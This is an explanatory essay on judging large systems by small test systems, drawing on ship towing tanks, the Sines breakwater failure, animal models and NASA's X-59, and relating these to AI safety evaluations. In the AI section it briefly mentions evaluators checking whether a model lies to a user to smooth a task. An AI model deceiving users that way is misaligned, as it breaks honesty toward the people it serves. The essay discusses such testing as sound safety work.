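# Extrapolating from small test systems: precedents from engineering and medicine, and what they imply for AI safety testing

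## What it means to judge a large system by a small one

Extrapolation from a test system means testing one thing to learn about another. Engineers and drug developers do it whenever the thing they care about is too expensive to build on a guess or too dangerous to try first. A shipyard tows a small hull through a tank because it cannot build a liner just to test the hull's shape, and a drug company doses rats because it cannot give thousands of patients a new compound to see whether it is poisonous. Somebody then has to decide how far the result holds for the liner or the patients. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because the AI systems that worry them most do not exist yet.

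The Army Corps of Engineers once used an unusually large model to test a plan for San Francisco Bay. From 1929 John Reber, a theatre producer with no engineering training, campaigned for two earth dams across the bay. Wollenberg's *John Reber* (2014) says they would have turned most of it into a pair of freshwater lakes and left about 15 percent open to the tides. Nobody could test the dams on the bay itself, so in 1957 the Corps, with money from Congress to study the plan, built a working replica in a warehouse in Sausalito. The replica covers an acre and a half, and its pumps run a full tidal cycle in 14 minutes, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Bay Model*. It reproduced currents, the movement of sediment and the mixing of fresh and salt water, according to the Corps's *Going with the Flow at the Bay Model*. Researchers tested Reber's plan on it in 1960. The results were discouraging,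 and in 1963 the Corps called the plan "infeasible by any frame of reference".

The replica had less to do with the plan's defeat than the story suggests, because the plan was already close to defeat when water first ran through the replica. In 1951 John Savage, a Denver engineer, had worked out that the lakes would run short of water in summer and that the land upstream would flood in winter, and later state studies reached equally unfavorable conclusions. No one built the dams, so no one learned whether the replica was right about them. Engineers can compare such a replica with the existing bay, tide by tide. A good match is reassuring, but it does not settle the question at issue, which was how the bay would behave with two dams in it.

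### Test system, target system and transfer

The replica in Sausalito is a test system, which researchers experiment on to learn about the bay, the target system. A result from the test system transfers if it also holds in the target system.

Philosophers of science use "target system" in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* separates two stages of work. Researchers first learn about the model, then translate those findings into knowledge about the target. Most of the trouble is in the translation. An accurate measurement on the test system can still mislead, because the two systems always differ somewhere. A small wooden car has the shape of the real car but not its material, and according to the encyclopedia, no scale model is faithful in every respect. Even where the resemblance is good, the numbers may need converting. A ship does not meet exactly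 a hundred times the water resistance of its 1:100 model. To convert one figure into the other, engineers need a theory of which quantities to match between the two (they call the matched state similitude).

Some results from a test system may transfer to the target while others do not, so each has to be judged separately. NASA designed the X-59, an experimental jet, to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump in place of a sonic boom. After its 25th flight, in August 2026, NASA (2026) reported that its controllability, its stability and the stresses on its frame closely matched what simulations had predicted. NASA had not yet measured the thump, because a second aircraft had accompanied every flight and its sonic booms drowned out any noise the X-59 made. So the predictions about handling had transferred, but the predictions about sound, the reason for building the aircraft, were still untested.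 The philosopher Lorenzo Sartori takes a similar view of laboratory animals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) summarises it, researchers have to justify each claim about the target separately, even if the species has a good record overall.

### Four substitutes for trying the real thing

When people cannot simply try the real thing, they have four main methods, which differ in what they replace.

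A scale model replaces the target with a physical copy of a different size. Car designers, for instance, put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn how air will flow around the full-size one.

A proxy subject is a living stand-in (an animal, a piece of tissue, a healthy volunteer) for the patients who will receive a treatment. Smallpox no longer circulates, so the developers of the smallpox drug TPOXX had no patients to test it on. Instead, they showed that the drug kept infected animals alive and checked its safety in healthy people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its information on TPOXX that drugs that work in animals do not always work in humans.

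A trial that uses a surrogate endpoint may study the right patients but measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. US law, as quoted in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, describes a surrogate endpoint as a marker that is "not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit" but predicts that benefit, or is reasonably likely to. Doctors testing a blood-pressure drug can measure the fall in pressure in a short trial instead of waiting years to count strokes, because many earlier trials have tied lower pressure to fewer strokes. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

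The remaining method keeps the real system and the real measurement and makes only the conditions gentler. Test pilots call this envelope expansion. They start at speeds and altitudes they have good reason to think are safe, then work outward in small steps. For the X-59's second flight, NASA (2026) planned to reach about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, check that everything worked, and then go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. The eventual target was 925 mph at 55,000 feet.

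Testing the real system in small steps is probably the right choice where it is available, but somebody has to build the system first, and even the first step may be large. NASA described the X-59's first flight as its biggest leap, because the aircraft went from sitting on the ground to being in the air. It had never flown before, so confidence that the flight would be safe had to come from other sources, including computer models and wind tunnels. Most serious testing programmes similarly use several of the four methods together, each covering a step that the others cannot.

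Another difficulty is that researchers choose test systems partly for convenience. Biologists like animals that are small, cheap and quick to breed, and they have bred laboratory strains to be as uniform as possible so that one laboratory can repeat another's experiment. But a mouse from a very standard strain in a very standard cage can be a poorer guide to humans, who vary more and live in more varied conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these animals describes researchers who now deliberately re-expose laboratory mice to microbes for this reason. Outside biology too, controlling a test system more tightly lets testers learn more about it but may make it less like the system they want to understand.

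### False alarm and false reassurance

An extrapolation about safety can fail in two directions. In a false alarm, the test system shows a danger that the target system does not have. For example, a compound might poison rats because of a quirk of their digestion but be harmless to people. In a false reassurance, the test system looks safe but the target system is not. Chimpanzees infected with HIV do not develop AIDS as humans do, so anyone who had judged the virus by chimpanzees alone would have badly underestimated its danger to humans.

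Some invented figures show how these errors trade off. Suppose engineers test 1,000 designs, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 90 of the dangerous designs but also rejects 180 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 730 designs that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1 in 73. False alarms outnumber false reassurances by 180 to 10, but the false reassurances do more harm overall if one accident is more than 18 times as harmful as rejecting one safe design. For a bridge or a chemical plant the ratio is surely far higher than 18, which is the main reason false reassurance matters more for safety. It also makes sense for testers to set the bar so that doubtful designs fail, and to accept more false alarms as a result.

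False reassurance is also harmful because people act on it. They remove precautions, build more copies of the system and stop looking for the problem, so the danger grows unnoticed. A false alarm usually leads to a delay or a cancelled project. That can be a real loss, as when a useful drug fails in rats for a reason peculiar to rats and never reaches the patients it would have saved, but the loss seldom spreads.

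False alarms are also hard to see afterwards. If the Sausalito replica was wrong about Reber's lakes, nobody will ever know. A false reassurance usually comes to light when a structure collapses or trial volunteers fall ill, and an inquiry follows. The historical record therefore contains many successes and disasters, but very few good designs that were abandoned because of a bad test.

The invented example gave the test's error rates. In practice, testers have to find them, and the direct way is to try many target systems and compare the results, which is what they wanted to avoid. Philosophers call this problem the "extrapolator's circle". As Reiss (2017) describes it, following Daniel Steel's 2008 work, the model differs from the target in important ways, and the target is harder to study. For example, to know that a rat is a fair stand-in for a human when testing a poison, a toxicologist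 would need to know how the human body handles that poison, but a toxicologist who fully knew this would not need the rat.

*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolation from animals, argues that any account of the practice must explain both how an inference can be justified even though the model and the target differ in ways that affect the result, and how researchers can establish that a model is suitable while having only limited knowledge of the target. The paper's answer is to compare the mechanisms in the two systems, a method it calls comparative process tracing.

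This circularity is less of a problem than it sounds, because partial knowledge can be enough. A toxicologist may know that rats and humans break down a certain family of compounds in the same way without knowing everything about a new member of that family. In many trades, the target is also eventually built many times. A shipyard that has launched fifty hulls can compare them with their models to see how far off the models were. This kind of check isn't possible when there is only one target, or none so far.

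### Why AI researchers look to these precedents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers set these numbers by training the model. They run it on an enormous number of examples, measure how far its output is from the output they wanted, and repeatedly adjust the numbers slightly to narrow the gap. The AI models behind chatbots are large language models, which first learn this way to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

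Nobody wrote an AI model's behaviour into its program, so developers can't look it up there and depend heavily on tests. A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. Evaluators might check whether the model can break into a practice network, or whether it lies to the user when lying would make a task go more smoothly.

The result is evidence about the AI model tested, but researchers and developers also offer such results as evidence about later, more capable models. Today's model is then the test system and its successor is the target system, so "small" here means less capable. They cannot test the successor because no one has trained it yet. Even after training, some tests will be too dangerous to run, because the only sure way to learn what an AI model does with a real opportunity to cause serious harm is to give it one. Evaluators therefore work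 in closed test environments where the model cannot do much damage, which means they must also extrapolate from behaviour in the test environment to behaviour in the world.

A mistake in either direction would do harm. A false alarm might hold back a useful AI model for months, and a false reassurance might lead developers to release a dangerous one to millions of people without special precautions.

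Researchers disagree about whether safety results from current AI models will transfer to more capable ones. Optimists cite aircraft that flew much as wind tunnel tests had predicted, while pessimists cite drugs that seemed harmless in animals but then injured people.

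## Ship hulls in Froude's towing tank

A shipyard that takes an order for a new ship has to promise how fast the ship will go at a given engine power. *Verification and Validation of CFD Based Form Factors as a Combined CFD/EFD Method* (Korkmaz, Werner and Bensow, 2021) explains that if the estimate is too optimistic, the ship fails its speed trial and the yard pays a penalty, but if it is too cautious, the customer goes to another yard. For more than a century, yards have made the estimate by towing a scale model through a long tank of water.

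People towed model hulls long before they could do much with the results. In the 1790s a Colonel Beaufoy ran an extended series of tests on variously shaped bodies in a London dock, according to a nineteenth-century article reprinted as HackerNoon's *experimental aid in the design of high speed steamships*. The Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models* says that many early experimenters failed to scale their results up to full size. Scaling is difficult because a ship's resistance comes both from the friction of water along its hull and from the waves it raises. These grow with size at different rates, so no single multiplier converts a model's total resistance into a ship's. An experimenter who used one could even have picked the worse of two hull shapes.

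William Froude (1810–1879), an English engineer, found a way round this problem. He had worked on railways until Isambard Kingdom Brunel asked him to study the stability of ships at sea.

### Swan and Raven

In 1867 Froude built models of two experimental hulls. Raven had a sharp bow, based on a theory by the shipbuilder John Scott Russell, and Swan was blunter. He made each in three sizes, 3, 6 and 12 feet long, and towed them behind a steam launch on the River Dart in Devon, recording the speed and the pull on the cable. Swan had the lower resistance, according to a short online biography, *William Froude* (2014).

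Testing at three sizes mattered more than comparing the shapes. It gave Froude a scale series (the same test repeated at several sizes), so he could see how resistance changed with hull size. Tests at one size could have shown him only which small hull was easier to tow.

Froude arrived at the law of comparison, which the U.S. Naval Institute set out in an early account of model tanks. If two hulls have the same shape, and one is D times as long as the other and runs √D times as fast, its resistance apart from friction will be D³ times as great. Froude's 12-foot hull was four times as long as the 3-foot one, so for a fair comparison it should go twice as fast, and its resistance apart from friction should be 64 times as large. A French scientist, F. Reech, had already published the principle, but Scientific American Supplement's *Experimental Aid In The Design Of High Speed Steamships* argues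 that Froude discovered it independently.

Wind and waves on the river disturbed the measurements, so Froude asked the Admiralty for an indoor tank. The Admiralty gave him £2,000 and told him to pay for any overrun himself, according to Barton, the historian of the Royal Institution of Naval Architects. Froude built the 85-metre tank at his home in Torquay in 1872. He made the models of paraffin wax, which was easy to shape and could be melted down and reused. A carriage on rails towed each model at a steady speed, and a spring's stretch measured the resistance.

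### Separating friction from the rest

The law of comparison does not hold for friction, so Froude had to subtract the model's friction from its measured resistance before scaling up, then add the ship's own friction afterwards. He needed to know both, so he measured friction separately by towing flat planes edgeways, which raised hardly any waves. The planes were about 19 inches wide and up to 50 feet long, and he coated them with varnish, tinfoil, paraffin, calico or sand.

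He published the results in 1874 in his *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments*. At 600 feet per minute, a varnished surface 2 feet long met a resistance of 0.41 pounds per square foot, but one 50 feet long met only 0.25. Froude reasoned that the front of a long surface drags water along with it, so the back moves through water already moving in the same direction. Rougher surfaces also met more resistance. Over 50 feet, calico met 0.474 pounds per square foot, nearly twice as much as varnish.

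Froude's longest plane was 50 feet and ships were 300 feet or more, so estimating a ship's friction from his planes was itself an extrapolation. He had no good theory to support it, and admitted that the law governing the decrease with length "has yet to be discovered". He worked out two extreme cases, one in which friction per square foot kept falling at the same rate all the way to 300 feet, and one in which it stopped falling at 50. Friction was falling so slowly by 50 feet that the two totals did not differ greatly, and the true value had to lie between them. The argument is modest but good, because it let him put limits on the error without knowing the law.

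Froude could now predict a ship's resistance from a scale model. He towed the model, measured its total resistance, and subtracted the friction of a flat surface with the same length, area and finish. He scaled up the remainder by the law of comparison, then added the friction of a flat surface with the length and area of the ship's hull.

### The Greyhound trials

The first model in the Torquay tank was of HMS Greyhound, a naval sloop. The Admiralty also had the real ship towed at sea so Froude could compare its measured resistance with the model's prediction. The two agreed closely, and Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* later said that he had "demonstrated conclusively the value of his methods".

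"Conclusively" is too strong, because the close agreement depended on a value that Froude had to assume for the friction of the Greyhound's hull. On his own test planes, a calico surface had nearly twice the friction of a varnished one, and choosing a value within that range could make a fairly poor prediction look good.

The trial still tested whether the scale model was right about the waves. Friction rises roughly with the square of speed, but wave resistance climbs much more steeply as a ship approaches its top speed. Changing the assumed roughness moves the whole friction curve up or down, so it would not have produced a steep climb at the right speeds if the scale model had been wrong about the waves.

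The shipbuilder Alfred Yarrow later had a torpedo boat towed, and the prediction from its scale model was about 3 percent off. The Admiralty trusted the method enough to change a design. Its constructors had planned some vessels 110 feet long and only 26 feet wide, but Froude tested models of various breadths and found that a much wider hull would do better. The finished ships confirmed this, according to HackerNoon's reprint.

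### The pi theorem

Froude established his law by experiment, but an engineer can also derive it by dimensional analysis, which uses the units of the quantities involved to work out how they can be related. The central result of dimensional analysis is the Buckingham pi theorem, which the American physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914, although others had proved versions of it before him.

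Suppose a physical law relates n quantities whose units involve k independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time. According to the theorem, the law can be rewritten as a relation among only n − k dimensionless groups, which are combinations of the quantities in which the units cancel.

The reason is that metres and seconds are human conventions, and a true law has to hold whichever units people choose. With k independent dimensions, an engineer can choose k units freely to make k of the quantities equal exactly 1, as long as those quantities have independent dimensions. These quantities then drop out of the equation. The other n − k are now multiples of units made from the first k, so they are pure numbers, and the law can only be a relation among them.

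The usual analysis of a ship of a given shape uses six quantities: the resistance R, the water's density ρ, the speed V, the length L, the strength of gravity g, and the water's viscosity μ (roughly, how syrupy it is). Their units involve mass, length and time, so they form 6 − 3 = 3 dimensionless groups.

To find them, take the ship's own length L as the unit of length. For the unit of time take L/V, the time the ship needs to travel its own length, and for the unit of mass take ρL³, the mass of a cube of water with sides as long as the ship. Length, speed and density are now all equal to 1. The other three quantities become:

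- **Resistance.** The unit of force is mass times length divided by time squared, or ρL³ × L ÷ (L/V)² = ρV²L². Resistance becomes R/(ρV²L²), a resistance coefficient.
- **Gravity.** The unit of acceleration is L ÷ (L/V)² = V²/L, so gravity becomes gL/V². Engineers turn this upside down and take the square root, which gives the Froude number, V/√(gL).
- **Viscosity.** The unit is mass divided by length and time, or ρVL, so viscosity becomes μ/(ρVL). Turned upside down, it is the Reynolds number, ρVL/μ.

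The whole problem therefore reduces to

R/(ρV²L²) = f(Froude number, Reynolds number).

The Froude number governs the waves, because gravity pulls them back down, and the Reynolds number governs the friction. The theorem doesn't determine the function f, so engineers have to find it by testing. But f is the same for a scale model and a ship of the same shape, so if the two have the same Froude and Reynolds numbers, they also have the same resistance coefficient.

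Froude's law follows if we ignore friction. The Reynolds number then drops out, and two hulls with the same Froude number have the same resistance coefficient, so their resistances are proportional to V²L². At the same Froude number, a hull D times as long goes √D times as fast. V² therefore grows by a factor of D and L² by D², so resistance grows by D³.

Engineers distinguish three kinds of similarity between a scale model and the full-size ship. Geometric similarity means that every length on the model is the same fraction of the corresponding length on the ship, and corresponding angles are equal. Kinematic similarity means that the water moves in the same direction at matching points, with speeds in one fixed ratio. Dynamic similarity means that all the forces at matching points are in one fixed ratio. A geometrically similar model has all three, called full similitude, if every relevant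 dimensionless group has the same value for the model and the ship.

### A ship and a 1:25 scale model

Ship testers can't quite reproduce all the conditions of a full-size ship with a scale model. Suppose the ship is 100 metres long and will travel at 10 metres per second. A 1:25 scale model is 4 metres long, and to match the ship's Froude number, the tank crew must tow it at 10/√25 = 2 metres per second.

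Matching the Reynolds number in the same water means keeping speed times length the same. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship therefore has to go 25 times as fast, at 250 metres per second, which is about the cruising speed of an airliner. Even if a carriage could reach that speed, the Froude number would be 125 times too high and the model's waves would not match the ship's. Matching both numbers at once would require a liquid whose ratio of viscosity to density is 1/125 of water's, and even mercury's is only down to about a ninth of water's.

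So the crew matches the Froude number and calculates the effect of the mismatch in the Reynolds number. For this they need the friction coefficient, which is the friction force divided by ½ρSV², where S is the area of hull under water. The International Towing Tank Conference (ITTC), the body that standardises these tests, adopted this formula in 1957:

friction coefficient = 0.075 / (log₁₀ Re − 2)²

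Re is the Reynolds number, which in fresh water is about 1 billion for the ship, so the coefficient is 0.075/7² = 0.00153. For the scale model, Re is about 8 million, whose logarithm is 6.90, so the coefficient is 0.075/4.90² = 0.00312. Relative to its size and speed, the scale model has about twice as much friction as the ship.

Suppose the model has 3 square metres of hull under water and the crew measures a total resistance of 36 newtons (an invented but realistic figure). The ship's underwater area is 25² times as large, or 1,875 square metres.

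| | Scale model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 m | 100 m |
| Speed | 2 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Froude number | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reynolds number | 8 million | 1 billion |
| Friction coefficient | 0.00312 | 0.00153 |
| Friction | 18.7 N | 143,500 N |
| Remaining resistance | 17.3 N | 270,000 N |
| Total resistance | 36 N | 413,500 N |

The formula gives the friction in both columns. Subtracting the model's friction from the 36 newtons gives its remaining resistance, and multiplying that by 25³, or 15,625, gives the ship's. At 10 metres per second, the ship needs about 4.1 megawatts to overcome its total resistance, before propeller losses.

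### What the theorem leaves to the engineer

The theorem cannot show that an engineer's list of variables is complete. Suppose the engineer left out viscosity. The remaining five quantities, with three base dimensions, would give two dimensionless groups, the resistance coefficient and the Froude number. A scale model towed at 2 metres per second would match the ship's Froude number exactly, so the analysis would imply perfect similitude. The engineer would then multiply the model's entire resistance of 36 newtons by 15,625 and predict 562,500 newtons for the ship, which is 36 percent too high even though the algebra is correct.

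Dimensional analysis can sometimes expose a variable that doesn't belong. If a student lists the mass of the bob among the things that determine how long a pendulum takes to swing, mass drops out, because nothing else on the list has mass in its units to cancel it. But dimensional analysis can't identify a missing variable. Froude's experiments with calico and sand showed that roughness affects friction, so the height of the roughness belongs among the variables for a hull and adds a fourth dimensionless group. Surface tension can matter for very small models, and someone testing a breakwater might need to include the strength of its concrete. Engineers learn which variables matter from experiments, theories of the forces involved, and sometimes accidents.

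### The modern method and its errors

The ITTC chose its 1957 friction formula partly for convenience. Korkmaz (2023) describes the choice in *Assessment of Experimental, Computational, and Combined EFD/CFD Methods for Ship Performance Prediction*. Shipyards had moved from riveted to smoother welded hulls, and the existing formulas now predicted too much resistance. To match sea trials, testers had to use a very small or even negative roughness allowance. The ITTC wanted a formula that would avoid this and give more consistent results between models of different sizes. It called the 1957 formula "an interim solution", and towing tanks still use it.

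In 1978 the ITTC adopted the standard method for converting tank results to full scale, after comparing predictions with about 1,000 sea trials. The method follows Froude's in outline, with two main additions.

The form factor, k, corrects for the shape of the hull. Froude treated a hull's friction as that of a flat surface, but water speeds up and slows down around a curved hull, which adds resistance that also depends on viscosity. The 1978 method multiplies the flat-surface friction by 1 + k, using the same k for the scale model and the ship. Testers find k by towing the model slowly, when it makes hardly any waves. In Istanbul Technical University's *Tutorial 01*, students divide the total resistance coefficient by the friction coefficient at several low speeds, plot the results, and extend a straight line to zero speed. They read off 1 + k there because the only resistance left is viscous.

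The choice of k noticeably changes the prediction. If the ship in the example has a k of 0.2, a typical value, the viscous part of the model's resistance rises from 18.7 to 22.5 newtons. That leaves less resistance to multiply by 15,625, and the predicted total for the ship falls 7 percent, from 413,500 to about 384,000 newtons.

Even with the form factor and separate terms for roughness and air resistance, predictions differ systematically from how ships perform at sea. Testers therefore add a correction, the correlation allowance, based on past comparisons between the two. Using these comparisons is how they get round the extrapolator's circle. The ITTC gives a standard formula for the allowance but lets each tank maintain its own.

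Korkmaz and colleagues compared the standard method's power predictions with 78 sea trials of cargo ships between 200 and 355 metres long, all tested as models in one Swedish tank. The ratio of measured to predicted power had a standard deviation of 5.6 percent. About 71 percent of predictions were within 5 percent of the trial result, and 9 percent were off by more than 10 percent. The researchers had first shifted the results so that the median error was zero, so these figures measure only the scatter from ship to ship and would not show whether the tank's raw predictions were all too high by the same proportion.

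Some of the scatter also comes from the trials. A single sea trial has an uncertainty of around 10 percent, and ships built to the same design gave different results. Korkmaz and colleagues calculated that even a perfect prediction for each design would have left a standard deviation of 3.6 percent. When they replaced the form factor from the slow towing tests with one from a computer simulation, and the 1957 formula with a newer friction line, the scatter fell from 5.6 to 4.2 percent. Better predictions may therefore not reduce it much further, at least for ships like these.

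The form factor changes with size, although the method assumes it stays the same. For two standard test hulls, Korkmaz found that 1 + k was lower at model scale than at full scale, by about 9 percent for a tanker and 6 percent for a container ship. The interim formula seems to cause most of this difference, because it nearly vanished with friction lines calculated by computer. Korkmaz also tried simulating full-size ships without tank tests, but this was somewhat less accurate than predicting from scale models. Combining the two methods gave the best results.

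The method has a more serious problem with ships whose flat stern sits deep in the water. Such a stern drags a pocket of swirling water behind it. Korkmaz, Werner and Bensow explain in *Scaling of wetted-transom resistance for improved full-scale ship performance predictions* (2022) that the drag coefficient of this pocket stays about the same from scale model to ship, whereas the friction coefficient falls by roughly half. The form factor k scales the pocket's drag down along with the friction, so the prediction for the ship comes out too low. The ITTC warns testers not to find k in the usual way for these ships but offers no alternative. Korkmaz and colleagues proposed two, and both brought predictions considerably closer to the trials.

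A correlation allowance could in principle absorb this error too, but calculating one requires trials of similar ships in similar conditions. Many cargo ships have a deeply submerged stern only when heavily loaded, and shipyards hardly ever run speed trials at that draught. International rules nonetheless require the official energy-efficiency rating to be given for that draught, so the rating is based on scale-model tests that can be checked against very few real ships.

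## The Sines breakwater and what scale models get wrong

In the 1970s Portugal built a breakwater at Sines, on its Atlantic coast, to shelter a new port for oil tankers of up to a million tonnes. The breakwater was 2 kilometres long and stood in up to 50 metres of water. *Failure of the breakwater at Port Sines, Portugal* (Edge, Baird and colleagues, 1982) describes the combination of such deep water and such a rough sea as previously untried. Engineers tested the design in a wave tank, but in February 1978, when construction was nearly complete, a storm stripped away most of the breakwater's protective blocks.

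These blocks, called armour, covered a long heap of rubble. The designers chose the dolos, a concrete block shaped like an H with one leg twisted 90 degrees. Dolosse hook into one another, so they stay in place in waves that would roll away plain blocks of the same weight. Many designers in the 1970s favoured them for this reason, according to Kennisbank Waterbouw's *Dolos*. At Sines each dolos weighed 42 tonnes and had no steel reinforcement.

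### The wave-tank tests

Portugal's National Civil Engineering Laboratory (LNEC) tested a scale model of a slice of the breakwater in a tank 50 metres long. Morais described the tests in *Irregular Wave Attack on a Dolos Breakwater* in 1974, during construction. The designers expected a storm with a significant wave height (the average height of the highest third of the waves) of 11 metres about once a century. In such a storm they would accept damage to up to 1 percent of the armour. In a ten-year storm, with 8.5-metre waves, they would allow the blocks to rock but not shift.

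The researchers ran irregular waves at model blocks representing 30-tonne dolosse and counted how many moved. In one series of 11 tests under nominally identical conditions, the damage ranged from 5 to 35 percent. Morais attributed the scatter largely to how the blocks had been placed, and feared that the real breakwater would be just as sensitive. The designers raised the weight to 40 tonnes, and the heavier blocks met their criterion in further tests.

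Hudson's formula, a standard rule for sizing armour, suggested that 40 tonnes was more than enough:

weight = ρH³ / [K(s − 1)³ cot α]

Here H is the wave height, ρ is the density of the concrete, s is that density divided by the density of seawater, and α is the angle of the slope. K is a stability coefficient found by testing, and it is higher for block shapes that hold better. For Sines, H is 11 metres, ρ is 2.53 tonnes per cubic metre, s is 2.46, K is 22 and cot α is 1.5, which gives a weight of 33 tonnes. Morais doubted that the significant wave height was the right height to use. The formula also has no term for the strength of the concrete, so it gives the weight that will keep a block in place, assuming the block does not break.

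Morais warned that large movements could crack the blocks. He said the only way to limit this was to make them heavier than the wave tests required, though other engineers preferred to reinforce them. The risk of breakage was therefore known, but the tests could not measure it.

### The storm and the inquiries

The storm struck on 26 February 1978. *Breakwater Damage by Severe Storm Waves and Tsunami Waves* (Wiegel, 1982) reports that most people thought its significant wave height was below the design value of 11 metres. The storm still destroyed about two-thirds of the armour. Near two of the tanker berths, the concrete wall on top of the breakwater collapsed over lengths of 150 and 300 metres.

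Two members of an American investigating panel dived to 30 metres that August and swam along the face of the breakwater without seeing one intact dolos. Navy divers had already reported that almost all the underwater blocks were broken, even where the armour above the water looked sound. Storms in December 1978 and February 1979 then destroyed nearly all the remaining armour and the structure on top.

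The official Portuguese inquiry named the fragility of the dolosse as the primary cause. It also criticised the choice of design waves, the failure to consider how the seabed bends and concentrates waves, the management of the project, and the lack of exhaustive testing by LNEC. The American panel weighed five possible causes, including faulty construction and substandard materials, and did not try to single out one decisive error. A summary of its findings, *Report on the Damages to the Sines Breakwater, Portugal* (1980), describes a scenario in which unreinforced blocks broke on impact.

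Other explanations deserve some weight. *Overtopping Physical Model Tests for the Rehabilitation of Sines West Breakwater* (Reis, Neves and colleagues, 2010) lists several, including departures from the specification, an unfinished structure and the removal of heavy stones from the foot of the armour. Reis and colleagues think a combination of causes is most likely. Engineers later raised the hundred-year wave height for the repairs from 11 to 14 metres, so the original figure was probably too low. A low estimate can't fully explain the first collapse if the waves that day were below 11 metres, although the seabed may have focused the waves and made them higher at parts of the wall.

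The missing foot stones are harder to dismiss. Armour that slides down a slope also breaks as it tumbles, so broken dolosse on the seabed do not prove that breakage came first. The broken blocks beneath armour that still looked sound are better evidence that it did, because they had broken without the whole layer collapsing.

### Why the model blocks did not break

In *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models*, Heller (2011) attributes the failure partly to incorrect structural scaling. A scale of 1:80 is a reasonable example for working through the mechanism, because after the collapse LNEC tested repairs at 1:85 and a Dutch laboratory tested them at 1:78.

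Gravity governs waves on a breakwater, so testers match the Froude number, as they do for ships. In a 1:80 model, the waves are one-eightieth as high, and the water moves at 1/√80, or about one-ninth, of its full-scale speed. Each block's weight and the force of the water on it are both 80³ times smaller, but the concrete cross-section that carries the force is only 80² times smaller. The stress, or force divided by area, is therefore one-eightieth of the stress in the real block.

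Suppose a wave puts a stress of 4 megapascals on the narrow middle of a real dolos, and the concrete cracks at 3. (These two figures are invented, but 3 is realistic for concrete in tension.)

| | Breakwater | 1:80 scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Significant wave height | 11 m | 14 cm |
| Weight of one block | 42 tonnes | 82 g |
| Stress in the block | 4 MPa | 0.05 MPa |
| Strength if made of the same concrete | 3 MPa | 3 MPa |
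| Strength needed for a fair test | 3 MPa | 0.04 MPa |

The real block snaps, but the model block is 60 times as strong as it should be for its scale, so it rocks and perhaps shifts a little in the tank without breaking.

Scaling down reduces stress less when blocks knock together. Collision stress depends mainly on the speed of impact and on the material's stiffness and density, so with the same concrete it is roughly nine times lower in the scale model. A collision that caused 4 megapascals at full size would cause about 0.45 in the model, still only a seventh of what the concrete can bear.

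The tests failed to match the Cauchy number, a dimensionless group equal to ρV²/E, where E is the stiffness of the material. V² is 80 times smaller in the scale model, so E should be 80 times smaller too. Heller notes that a model structure made of the original material is too stiff by the scale factor, and LNEC's model dolosse were made of concrete, like the real ones.

By the same arithmetic, heavier blocks were only a partial remedy. A 40-tonne dolos is about 10 percent longer than a 30-tonne one, so the stress from its own weight is about 10 percent higher. The extra weight helps only if it reduces rocking enough to offset the added stress. Small dolosse can survive knocks that break large ones, and according to Kennisbank Waterbouw, engineers no longer use large ones.

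There had been a warning at Gansbaai in South Africa, where a storm in July 1970 broke many dolosse of about 17 tonnes, less than half the weight of those at Sines. Wiegel quotes an engineer who found that scale models of Gansbaai showed less damage than the real structure, mainly because the real blocks broke. The model blocks had rocked considerably, so the tests showed the movement that probably broke the real ones.

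Scale models have done better with breakwaters armoured in natural stone. A storm damaged one in San Pedro Bay, California, in 1939, and engineers later tested very similar sections at 1:30. The models ended up much the same shape as the damaged breakwater, although more of their stone moved. The comparison is rough because wave height varied in the storm but was nearly constant in the tank. But compact boulders mostly fail by rolling away, which a scale model can reproduce.

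### Matching one force ratio at a time

Engineers say a scale model has incomplete similitude when it matches only some of the relevant dimensionless groups, and they call the resulting errors scale effects. Heller explains that testers can match only one force ratio when the model uses the same fluid as the full-size structure, so every such model has some scale effects. Testers have to show that these are too small to matter.

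A model breakwater, like a model ship, cannot match both the Froude and Reynolds numbers. Surface tension, the force that holds droplets together, adds a third number to match, the Weber number, ρV²L/σ, where L is a length and σ is the surface tension. In a model that matches the Froude number, V² and L each fall by the scale factor, so the Weber number falls by the square of the scale factor. At a scale of 1:30, the Reynolds number is about 164 times too low and the Weber number 900 times too low.

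At Gebidem Dam in Switzerland, for example, engineers tested a 1:30 scale model of the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water over the dam. The flow in the model resembled the real flow, but the jet of water leaving the spillway took in a considerably different amount of air, because surface tension was relatively much stronger at the smaller scale. An engineer could therefore rely on the model for the rate of flow but not for the amount of air.

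Heller therefore recommends judging each quantity separately. Pfister and Chanson (2014), in *Two-phase air-water flows*, likewise report that small Froude models systematically underestimate how much air the water takes in, and that scale effects can alter bubble size even in fairly large models. LNEC's tests of Sines failed to show breakage, but they also exaggerated how much the blocks moved, because the concrete in the model dolosse had a density of 2.24 tonnes per cubic metre instead of 2.47. By Hudson's formula, blocks of the same size at that lower density would start to move in waves about 16 percent lower than they should.

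Scale effects usually weaken whatever the testers are studying. Viscosity and surface tension impede the water more in a scale model, so waves die away faster and the water carries relatively less sand. If the waves in the tank are too small, a sea wall can look safer than it is. Because scale effects usually act in this direction, testers can often tell which way a result is wrong even when they can't tell by how much.

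### How small is too small

The most direct way to measure scale effects is a scale series, like Froude's towing tests with hulls of three sizes. Heller, Hager and Minor ran seven such series in 2008 on the waves that landslides make in lakes. They used compressed air to shoot loose grains down a slope into a water channel 11 metres long, and measured the waves with a row of gauges.

One series of tests used water 40, 20 and 10 centimetres deep. The researchers scaled everything else to match, including the size and speed of the slide, the grains, and the spacing of the gauges, which shrank from 1 metre to 50 and then 25 centimetres. After conversion to a common scale, the main wave in 20 centimetres of water matched the one in 40 centimetres, but the wave in 10 centimetres was smaller.

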